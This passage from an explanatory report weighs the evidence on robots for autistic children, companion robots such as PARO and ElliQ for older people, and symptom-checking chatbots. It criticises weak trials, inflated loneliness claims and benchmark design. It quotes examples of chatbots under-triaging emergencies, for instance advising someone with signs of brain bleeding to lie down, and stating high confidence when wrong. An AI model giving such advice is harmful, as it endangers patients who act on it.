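| Empathy (higher is better) | Guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Anxiety (lower is better) | Guardian | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |

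Children who kept the robot became less anxious, but those who no longer had it did better on all three social measures. The children who kept it gave it an average usability score of 98 out of 100. One guardian in that group said the child still retreated to a corner with the robot when guests came. In the other group, a child covered her mother with a blanket and told her to rest.

The result may be due as much to parents as to the robot. Eleven of the 18 guardians who completed the study without the robot described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors. Guardians also supplied three of the four measures in the table and knew which group they were in, which may have biased their reports. The eyes test is less open to this bias, and its results were also better for children whose robot was removed. Because every child had already used the robot, the trial compares keeping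 it with losing it rather than with never having had one.

This doesn't contradict the Jibo study, because Jibo ran structured social games and Qrobot did not. But it does show why a robot's popularity is a poor measure of its social benefit.

How the trial's results are judged also depends on who chooses the outcome. A clinician who wanted better social skills would conclude that the robot should not be used. The autistic adults in the Scottish survey put mental health first, and anxiety was lower with the robot. Eight weeks of lower anxiety isn't the same as good mental health, and a child who sees less of other people might be worse off later. But calling social motivation the main outcome and anxiety a side effect would already mean taking a position on what matters.

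### A skill or a mask

The dispute is sharpest over behaviour that makes a child look less autistic. Masking, or camouflaging, means hiding autistic traits to fit in, and Hundt and colleagues cite research linking it to worse mental health. They describe eye contact as the most common application of these robots and note that many autistic people find it very uncomfortable or even painful. A clinician may record more eye contact as progress, but an autistic adult who spent years unlearning masking may see it as the start of the same habit.

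Counting glances can't distinguish a child who looks up out of interest from one who has learned to put up with discomfort. Hundt and colleagues also reject the assumption that the autistic person is always the one who needs to change. They cite experiments in which autistic people communicated well with each other, as did non-autistic people, and misunderstandings arose mainly between the two groups. If that is generally true, a robot that trains only the autistic child addresses only one side of the misunderstanding.

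But not every social skill involves masking. Asking for help, refusing something and telling a parent where it hurts are useful to the child whatever anyone else thinks of them. The child with the blanket also wasn't obviously hiding anything. The objection is therefore much weaker against teaching a child to communicate than against training eye contact for its own sake, where it is strong.

Parents and autistic adults also agree more than the Scottish ranking suggests. In *What should autism research focus upon?* (2014), a British study, both groups wanted research on skills for managing daily life. Autistic adults mentioned sensory difficulties, multitasking and anxiety, while parents stressed independence and safety. Priorities also vary between places. In *Autism community priorities in diverse low-resource settings*, a survey across India, respondents put self-help skills first and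 ranked speech and language therapy highest among interventions. The paper calls for more self-advocates in future surveys, so its ranking may not reflect what autistic people would choose.

*Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* (Han, Weng and Xu, 2026) raises concerns about AI therapy tools, including a possible mismatch with the goals of the neurodiversity movement, which sees autism as a natural variation. It also reports that evidence is limited on whether autistic people find such tools acceptable. Researchers could collect that evidence in the trials they already run.

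### When the child cannot say

Some autistic people are too young to rank 25 research topics, as a three-year-old would be, and some never speak. Spiel and colleagues found that researchers mostly rely on parents, on observation or on autistic adults looking back at childhood. Parents know the child but may want things the child doesn't. Observers who aren't autistic can misread what they see. In Spiel and colleagues' example, a child who keeps repeating that the door is open could be expressing distress, worry about the cat getting out, or pleasure. Autistic adults who answer surveys may have had very different childhoods from that of a child who doesn't speak. *Communication Research Priorities for Autism Research* makes a similar point about speaking and non-speaking people, and recommends including members of different autistic subgroups.

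Co-produced research, in which autistic people help to run a study as well as take part in it, gives them a say in the decisions but can't remove these gaps. Autistic and non-autistic researchers designed the Scottish survey together. Hundt and colleagues consider a co-produced review by Wallbridge and colleagues the best in the field. It covers how to familiarise autistic people with a robot before a study and records who withdrew. Withdrawals matter because leaving may be the clearest way for a non-speaking child to express an opinion.

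According to Byford, David and colleagues designed their trials in consultation with parents, teachers and children. The consultation may have made the sessions more comfortable, but it doesn't show that the people consulted could have changed the goal. By contrast, Hundt and colleagues praise an emotion-recognition AI project because its researchers ended the experiment after negative feedback from autistic people.

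For young children, the closest substitute for consent is assent, a willingness to take part that researchers check repeatedly. Meng and colleagues explained the study to the children in simple terms, checked at each assessment that they still seemed willing, and let them stop at any time. They also told guardians to watch for signs that losing the robot had upset a child, such as sustained sleep disruption. Assent protects children during a study, but a child who agrees to play a picture game hasn't agreed that their social motivation needs to increase.

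Researchers could learn more by giving children real choices. Vagnetti and colleagues describe a study in Serbia and the UK in which 31 minimally verbal children controlled a robot from a tablet. The same tablet could also offer a different game, a person to play with or an end to the session, and the researchers could report what each child chose. Autistic adults, including some who don't speak, could decide with parents which skills are worth teaching. Trials could then measure both how well children learned those skills and how much strain the training caused, for example by recording distress and exhaustion in the hours after a session.

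## Companion robots for older people

Makers of companion robots for older people say the robots relieve loneliness or calm people with dementia. These aims are less controversial than training autistic children to make eye contact, because hardly anyone wants to be lonely or distressed. It is harder to establish how much of any improvement comes from the robot, since an older person may also cheer up because somebody visits or a bad month has ended. Researchers can't tell these causes apart without a comparison group.

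### A robot seal with its robotics switched off

PARO is a Japanese robot shaped like a baby harp seal and about as heavy as a newborn baby. It responds to the person holding it by moving its tail and flippers, opening and closing its eyes, and making seal noises. Early trials in dementia care had promising results, but staff or researchers led the sessions, so the benefit might have come from a cheerful human helper rather than from the robot.

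Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested the robotic seal PARO without a helper present during the sessions. They enrolled 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities and randomised whole facilities, since residents of the same facility might have handled each other's seals. Nine facilities (138 residents) received PARO, ten (140 residents) received PARO with its robotic features disabled, and nine (137 residents) continued with usual care. In the two groups given seals, a research assistant handed each resident a seal with a scripted introduction, left, and collected it 15 minutes later, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Assistants filmed the residents at intervals, and coders timed how long each one looked at the seal, spoke, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation.

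The switched-off seal has the same fur and face as the working one and comes with the same visit. It therefore splits the robot's total effect into two parts:

PARO − usual care = (PARO − switched-off seal) + (switched-off seal − usual care)

The improvement can be split into the effect of the robotics, meaning the seal's movement, sounds and responses, and the effect of everything else, such as having something soft to hold and a visitor who brings it. Agitation measured from video improved by 3.33 points after ten weeks, of which 1.28 came from the robotics and 2.05 from the rest, so about 60% of the improvement also occurred with an inactive seal. For pleasure, the robotics accounted for 0.79 of the 1.12 points. These shares are rough because none of the separate parts differed significantly from zero.

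The table gives the statistically significant differences after ten weeks, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | PARO compared with switched-off seal | PARO compared with usual care | Switched-off seal compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | no seal to look at | no seal to look at |
| Talking | 0.29 more | not compared | not compared |
| Pleasure | not significant | 0.20 more | not significant |
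| Neutral expression | not significant | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on video | not significant | 0.12 less | not significant |
| Agitation rated by staff | not significant | not significant | not significant |

The robotics clearly held residents' attention. That has some value for people who otherwise spent much of the afternoon sitting, wandering or asleep, but it is a different benefit from being calmer or happier. Without the switched-off seal for comparison, the trial would have appeared to show that PARO's technology caused the whole improvement in mood and agitation. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be an effective choice where money is short. But the trial didn't establish that the toy and the robot are equally good, and the robot could still have a modest advantage in pleasure.

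The trial also lasted long enough to show the novelty wearing off. In the first week, residents showed much more pleasure with PARO than with the switched-off seal, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. The average increase in pleasure during a PARO session fell from 6.2 points in week 1 to 2.7 in week 10. Five weeks after the seals were removed, almost no benefit remained. Researchers running a one-week trial would have concluded that the robotics made people happier, and most of the studies with older adults in the review of persuasive health robots lasted a week or less.

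In weeks 1 and 5, the PARO group showed more anger than the usual-care group. The videos showed that this came from a few residents, who were angry because PARO had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or somebody had taken it away. An average satisfaction score could easily have hidden this anger, which Moyle and colleagues regard as a possible adverse effect.

### The work a robot makes for staff

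The staff ratings in the table are the weakest part of the trial. Many care workers left the 14-question agitation form unfinished or blank, and the published average changes cover only 209 of the 415 residents. When a form was missing, the researchers reused the resident's previous score, which can hide real changes.

In the trial, research assistants brought and collected the seals, but a care home that bought PARO would need its own staff to do it. If fetching, explaining, cleaning and putting away a seal took five minutes per session, three sessions a week for each of 40 residents would take ten hours of staff time.

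*Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), an ethnography by the anthropologist James Wright, describes the months he spent recording daily life in a Japanese nursing home that was trying out three robots. Care workers gave up on Hug, a lifting machine, within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood next to it and copied its movements. Staff and residents liked PARO more, but staff had to keep watch because one resident kept trying to pull off its fur and another refused to eat or go to bed without it.

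Standard scales would miss most of these problems. A woman who won't eat without her robot seal would score very well for engagement, and an agitation scale doesn't measure the extra work for the care worker who must find the seal before dinner. Wright's account covers one home and robots that are now several years old, so it can't show how common such problems are. Future trials could build on it by measuring how many minutes staff spend on the robot and recording what they would otherwise have done with that time.

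A newer trial seems to suggest the opposite. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* assigned six group homes, with 85 participants who had dementia, to one or three self-directed sessions a week for a month. Caregivers' burden scores fell significantly in the homes with three sessions, but the improvement in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. The burden questionnaire measures how much residents' symptoms distress their caregivers, not how long caregivers spend looking after the robot, so they could feel less distressed and still have more to do. Every home also had PARO, so the trial had no comparison group without it.

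*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends structured PARO sessions with trained staff over leaving the robot in a common room. This may well work better than the unassisted sessions in Australia. But the sessions would again include a human helper, so the fair comparison would be with an equally well-trained helper using an ordinary soft toy.

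### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ is a talking robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a small table lamp, with a head that lights up and turns towards the user, and it comes with a screen. It tells jokes, plays music, makes video calls and reminds people to take their medication. Unlike most voice assistants, it starts conversations itself. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics launched it commercially in 2022, and New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to older residents for free. The office had handed out 750 of its 900 robots by December 2023, according to *Chatty new AI-based companion robots* (Spencer, 2023).

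In August 2023, the New York State Office for the Aging and the company that makes ElliQ announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" in a press release (NYSOFA, 2023). The figure is based on 107 older people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, is one of the paper's co-authors.

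The wording suggests that loneliness almost disappeared. Spencer's report gives Skuler's own, much weaker claim that more than 90% of users report lower levels of loneliness. If 100 people each score 50 on a loneliness scale and 95 of them improve by one point, 95% are less lonely, but average loneliness has fallen by less than 2%.

A second set of figures comes from several programmes in the United States and Canada. The company presented a survey to 278 users, and 173 completed it. In *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, Andruszkiewicz (2023) announced that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. Broadbent and colleagues also report on 173 respondents out of 278, but in their paper 80% agreed or strongly agreed that the robot's company made them less lonely. The blog post doesn't explain its higher figure, which may include people who gave a milder answer,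 since the paper's figure for improved quality of life rises from 74% to 90% when it includes people who answered "somewhat better".

Even the 80% says little about ElliQ's effect, mainly because of who answered and how:

- **Non-respondents.** The 105 people who didn't respond had used the robot on fewer days. If none of them felt less lonely, the share among all 278 would be about 50%. If all of them did, it would be about 88%.
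- **Early drop-outs.** The survey went only to people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, so anyone who gave up in the first month had no chance to answer.
- **The interviewer.** ElliQ presented the survey itself. Some people may find it awkward to tell a friendly voice in their living room that it hasn't helped.
- **No earlier score and no comparison group.** People judged for themselves whether they had become less lonely, and nobody asked the same questions of similar people without a robot.

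People who stop using a companion robot can have good reasons. In *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (2026), Kang, Kim and Pelish reported interviews with nine people who had received the robot from a local office for the aging. The participants found it helpful for loneliness, but two had returned it because of drawbacks such as worries about privacy. Nine people are too few to estimate a return rate, but the interviews reached people whom the company's survey would probably have missed.

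Baycrest's registry entry *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* describes a randomised trial that compared eight weeks with ElliQ to eight weeks on a waiting list. Baycrest planned to recruit 100 people aged 70 or over who lived alone, and enrolled 54. The entry marks the trial as completed but gives no results. In 2024, Broadbent and colleagues wrote that randomised trials were still needed, and Elizabeth Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step would be to give half the participants ElliQ and the other half something else.

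Entrepreneur's *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* repeated the 95% figure in 2026, while public programmes in New York, Florida and New Jersey were giving the robot away. By then the figure was out of date. The company updates ElliQ's software every three to four weeks, so the robot had probably gone through more than 30 updates since the announcement.

### Why heavy use and happy users prove little

According to Skuler, the average user interacts with ElliQ more than 30 times a day, even after six months. This is decent evidence that people keep using the robot. But ElliQ prompts people several times a day, so the count may partly reflect how often it speaks first. More frequent prompts could raise usage even if people enjoyed the robot less. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found it intrusive or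 patronising when robots started conversations.

The psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad argues that loneliness pushes people to look for company, as hunger pushes them to look for food, and that a robot might dull the feeling without meeting the need. Someone who talks to the companion robot ElliQ all day could be getting better or giving up on other people, and the usage count would be the same. Greg Olsen, the director of New York's Office for the Aging, replies that many older people have no family or friends to turn to. That is a good argument for giving them some kind of support, but it doesn't show that a robot helps more than a regular phone call from a volunteer.

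Gratitude also makes satisfaction hard to interpret. The older people in these programmes got ElliQ for free, and some may have feared losing it if they complained. Blind people in the Maryland study of Be My AI had much less to lose, but still praised descriptions that hadn't helped them.

Loneliness also changes without any intervention. One early user interviewed by Fortune (2023) had lost her husband of 65 years the previous November and credited ElliQ with getting her through the following months. She may be right, but grief often eases over such a period anyway. And when a programme selects people for being very lonely, some will be having an unusually bad week, so their next score will probably be better whatever they receive, an effect known as regression to the mean.

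### A controlled trial with human operators

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people, with an average age of 82, who lived alone in and around Tokyo. They randomly assigned 36 of them to four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo. The other 37 got nothing until the trial was over, so that the researchers could measure how much loneliness changes without a robot. The main outcome was a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, with higher scores for greater loneliness.

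Among the 68 people who completed the trial, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, so the robot's estimated effect was 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Natural improvement was a small part of the total, which is mildly encouraging for programmes like New York's. However, when planning the trial, the researchers had taken 7 points as a meaningful difference, and the whole confidence interval is below that. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some of the 3.1 points could reflect hope among those with a robot and disappointment among those without one.

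The frequency of contact with friends and relatives didn't change significantly, so there was no clear sign that people withdrew from others, as Holt-Lunstad fears, or became more sociable. The study was a weak test of either effect because it lasted only four weeks and included only 68 people.

Trained human operators, on duty day and night, read each person's messages to BOCCO emo and wrote sympathetic replies, which the robot spoke aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. The trial therefore tested human attention delivered by a robot. It had no comparison equivalent to the switched-off seal, which here would have been the same operators answering by telephone.

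A follow-up analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, examined whose loneliness fell most, taking into account how lonely people were beforehand and how much social contact they had. The answer could help an agency decide who gets a robot first. But the analysis pooled both groups' periods with the robot, so it had no untreated comparison, and regression to the mean alone could make the loneliest people appear to benefit most.

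### Companion robots with language models

A language model could replace the operators at much lower cost, and developers are building robots that use one. Research has so far focused more on whether people like these robots than on whether the robots relieve loneliness. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people aged 20 to 30 tried a robot that follows its user around. They preferred the language-model version to two simpler ones, partly because it understood indirect requests. The trial could show that users do not need to memorise commands, but not whether an 85-year-old with poor hearing would feel safe with the robot following her.

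Satake (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, describes focus groups and home trials with the intended users: seventeen older people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. The studies examined acceptability rather than efficacy. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, participants saw potential value in the companionship but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy, and the robot replacing human contact.

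The same review describes mixed results for other recent companion robots. In a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, loneliness and depression improved more in the half who had an AI care robot. Fifteen people who repeatedly met a robot called LOVOT also became less lonely, but that study had no comparison group. Loneliness scores fell in some groups of people using another robot, Hyodol, but the changes were not statistically significant.

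Few studies last long enough for the novelty to wear off. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, included eight studies with 611 older people. The interventions, which also included voice assistants and computerised brain training, lasted 2 to 12 weeks. PARO's effect on pleasure fell by more than half in ten weeks. A language model might hold people's interest for longer because it can keep generating new conversation, but that is a guess until someone tests it in a trial lasting many months.

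Such a trial could include a control like the switched-off seal. One group would have a robot that holds conversations using a language model, and a second would have the same robot with only its music, quizzes and reminders. A third would get regular phone calls from a person. If the first two groups improved equally, the conversation would have added little. If the third improved most, an agency with a limited budget might do better to pay for callers.

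## Chatbots that advise the public on symptoms

Someone with a sudden headache can ask a chatbot what might be wrong and whether seeing a doctor can wait. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. But advice that seems helpful can be dangerous. Tanatarova describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died as a result.

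Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. Advice that is too urgent (over-triage) wastes time and crowds emergency departments, while advice that is not urgent enough (under-triage) can be fatal. A chatbot improves triage only if its answers are right and people act on them, so testing the answers alone doesn't show whether people will act on them.

### Ten written cases and 1,298 people

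In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested both halves. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

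The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of the cases. They randomly assigned participants to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The comparison is fair because many people would search the web if they didn't have a chatbot.

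### Two points at which the answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also gave the full text of each case directly to the models, so their results show how much performance fell when people were involved.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole case and names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
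| Participant names a relevant condition afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, from an average of 95% to about 69%, happened largely because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

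Two participants given the haemorrhage case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The first had read the same case but presumably didn't know this detail mattered.

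The second loss was that, in roughly half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose from the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance.

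The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that no more than about 48% of the control group named one. The chatbots made no detectable difference to whether participants chose the right level of care. Participants chose correctly in about 43% of cases overall, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

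Conversation was one problem with the level of care, and the models' own accuracy was another. Working alone, the models identified the right level in only 56% of cases. If participants had copied the model's answer every time, their accuracy would have risen by about 13 percentage points, to 56%.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Researchers typically measure a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams, so Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted how well people did when using the model. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the most widely used collection of such questions, and compared each model's score with its users' results for each case. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several, the model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its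 users got the case right.

The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results. This finding is less certain than the size of the gap because some question sets were very small. Only six questions covered tinnitus, so one answer changed the score by 17 points, and that much noise would weaken any correlation.

For the second check, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o received a case, played the patient in plain language and asked one of the three models for help. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, so the chatbots appeared to perform much better than they had with real people.

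A simulation that overstates every system's performance equally could still help a developer find the cases a system handles badly. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the simulated score on each case to the human score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients do ten points better on one case than on another, people do too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the level of care, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where simulated and human scores were unrelated.

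The simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Real participants forgot details, asked leading questions such as whether stress could be the cause, or trusted an answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident". One seems to have held back information to test the model. The result applies to one simulator with one set of instructions. A simulator trained on transcripts of real conversations might do better, but its developers would need a study with people to show that.

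### Old models and acted illnesses

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge could improve the advice on where to seek care. It could do little to help with naming conditions, since the models already did this in 95% of cases. To help users name conditions, a newer model would have to ask for the missing facts and make one recommendation clearly enough for people to remember it.

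Some evidence suggests that the design of the conversation matters. In a randomised experiment, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, lay people judged cases before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks a structured series of questions. Accuracy rose from 53% to 65% with Ada and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. Most of Ada's gain came from cases that people could safely treat at home, and the improvement on emergencies was not statistically significant. When someone's first judgement was wrong and Ada's advice was right, the person switched to the right answer only 37% of the time. Good questions may therefore help a tool give correct advice, but many people may still not follow it.

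*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip the difficulty of putting symptoms into words, because they begin with a case that somebody has already described. It proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan and leaves a useful summary for a doctor. A simulated patient can help check whether the model asks the key questions, but only a person can show whether those questions make sense to someone who is ill.

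The other main objection is that the participants were stand-ins for patients. They had no symptoms, were paid £2.25 each and risked nothing by giving a careless answer. Someone with real chest pain has much more reason to read the reply carefully, and can answer questions that a written case doesn't cover. But fear and pain can make people describe their symptoms badly, and patients have to notice those symptoms themselves, whereas the written cases listed them for the participants. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the participants did.

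A study from the University of Würzburg suggests that people leave things out even when they aren't acting. According to Techno-Science's *Patients do not behave the same way with an AI*, 500 people described an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read what they wrote. The descriptions for the chatbot were about a tenth shorter and less useful for medical assessment. SciTechDaily reports the same pattern among participants who really had the symptoms. The difference in length is modest, though, and it doesn't show how many people would get worse advice as a result.

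Smaller studies have followed real patients. *More than Decision Support* (2026) tracked 25 people with active health concerns through four weeks of chatbot use. Their average age was 25, younger than most people with serious illnesses. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, some anxious patients said that AI calmed them, while some who usually avoid doctors said it persuaded them to consider treatment. Actors can't provide this kind of evidence, but feeling calmer doesn't tell patients whether they were right to calm down. Someone with an undiagnosed blood clot might feel calmer too.

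### HealthBench: points from doctors

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025, replaces exam questions with conversations. It contains 5,000 of them, covering seven themes such as emergencies and responding under uncertainty, and 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Doctors have written a list of criteria for that particular conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a reply should not do. A second language model acts as the grader and decides which criteria the reply meets. The score for one conversation is

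score = (sum of points for the criteria met) / (sum of all positive points available)

and the overall score is the average across conversations.

An invented example shows what this can reward. Suppose a user describes a sudden, severe headache, and two models reply.

| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | met | not met |
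| Explains the possible causes | 7 | not met | met |
| Lists warning signs | 6 | not met | met |
| Asks how quickly the pain began | 5 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 4 | met | met |
| Score | out of 32 | 14 (44%) | 22 (69%) |

The long reply scores higher even though it leaves out the one instruction that could save the user's life. A 10-point penalty for not telling the user to go to hospital would cut its score to 38% and reverse the order. The ranking therefore depends on how well the doctors chose the criteria and weights.

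This is still a big improvement on exam questions. Developers can use HealthBench to check whether a reply includes what doctors consider essential, and whether a model asks for missing information when it should. They can also measure consistency by generating several replies to the same conversation and keeping the worst. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that scores dropped by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at seeking context. These results are from 2025, but checking the worst reply is just as useful for newer models.

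HealthBench can't measure either of the losses that Bean and colleagues found. The user's messages are fixed, so a model can earn points for asking a good question, but nobody answers it, and nobody reads the reply and decides what to do. Criteria that reward completeness might make the second loss worse, since Bean's participants already struggled to pick out the right condition from about two suggestions. The criteria also record what doctors want from a reply, and patients might want something else, such as a single clear instruction.

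### How often chatbots miss written emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service that it developed alongside HealthBench. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published an independent test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Half of the cases had a single correct level.

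| Correct level | Cases | Responses | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The study in the last row found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This rate is based on 64 responses to four cases, which covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many real emergencies the chatbot would miss, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

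The errors are still worrying. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also showed a suicide helpline banner inconsistently. The banner appeared in all 16 responses about a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same case included normal laboratory results.

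Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected to the exam-like format used by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same 60 cases in several formats on six general-purpose models from 2026. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region.

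The results for the chatbots were mixed. On the four emergency cases, under-triage was 17% with the original format and 50% when the models replied freely to messages written in a patient's own style. In every one of those free-text errors, the model advised getting care the same day, which the graders had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had nothing between that and "now". Adding a letter choice to the same messages lowered the rate to 21%.

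In 60% of the free-text answers, the more urgent advice depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report. A good doctor might do the same, but a test with a single message can't score it. Bean's participants also went wrong at this step, because only some of them supplied the missing details. Both triage studies are useful for finding faults in replies, but neither included people, so they can't show how often patients would go to the wrong place for care.

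Other tests have had different results. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five written emergency cases, while the NHS's online symptom checker missed one, for which it recommended a call with a nurse. Comparing chatbots with an existing service is useful, but five cases are very few. A system that missed 45% of emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of recognising all five.

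*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also asked the chatbots how confident they were. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. Almost 96% of all confidence ratings were high, so a patient could not have used them to tell good advice from bad. The test messages had a median length of 564 words, and a distressed person typing on a phone might give the chatbot much less information.

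### What patients did after a symptom check

Research on symptom assessment has relied largely on what people say they will do with the advice instead of on their observed behaviour, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. For example, *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions that members of the public completed on one symptom-checking website, but it records only the care that users said they intended to seek.

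*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tracked where patients went for care after using Ada in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, between November 2023 and October 2024. The patients said what care they planned to get, answered Ada's questions, read its report on likely conditions and urgency, and then stated their plan again. The researchers checked CUF's records for the next 14 days and emailed patients who had no recorded visit.

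The study enrolled 1,470 adults and established what 721 of them did. The table covers the 717 who had also stated a plan beforehand.

| Type of care | Planned before using Ada | Actually used |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

People's intentions predicted their behaviour poorly. Only 45% got the kind of care they had said they would seek after reading Ada's report. Plans to see a specialist rose slightly, but people saw specialists much less often than they had planned, which a study of intentions alone would not have shown.

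The paper's discussion refers to fewer emergency visits, but the table shows more people using emergency care than had planned to. This isn't necessarily bad, because a panel of CUF doctors judged 95 of the 132 emergency visits it reviewed appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not originally intended to go. If they went because of Ada's advice, this may be the most valuable result in the study, but they may also have gone because their symptoms got worse.

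In the headline result, which covers care outside the emergency department, the panel rated 30% of patients' original plans as appropriate, compared with 64% of what they actually did. The share of appropriate plans had risen only to 35% by the time patients finished reading the report. The rest of the improvement came afterwards, when the app offered buttons for booking a video consultation or another appointment, so an easy way to book a GP may have helped more than the AI's assessment. The panel also worked from the notes of completed visits, and a GP's record of dealing with a problem successfully may have made a GP look like the right choice.

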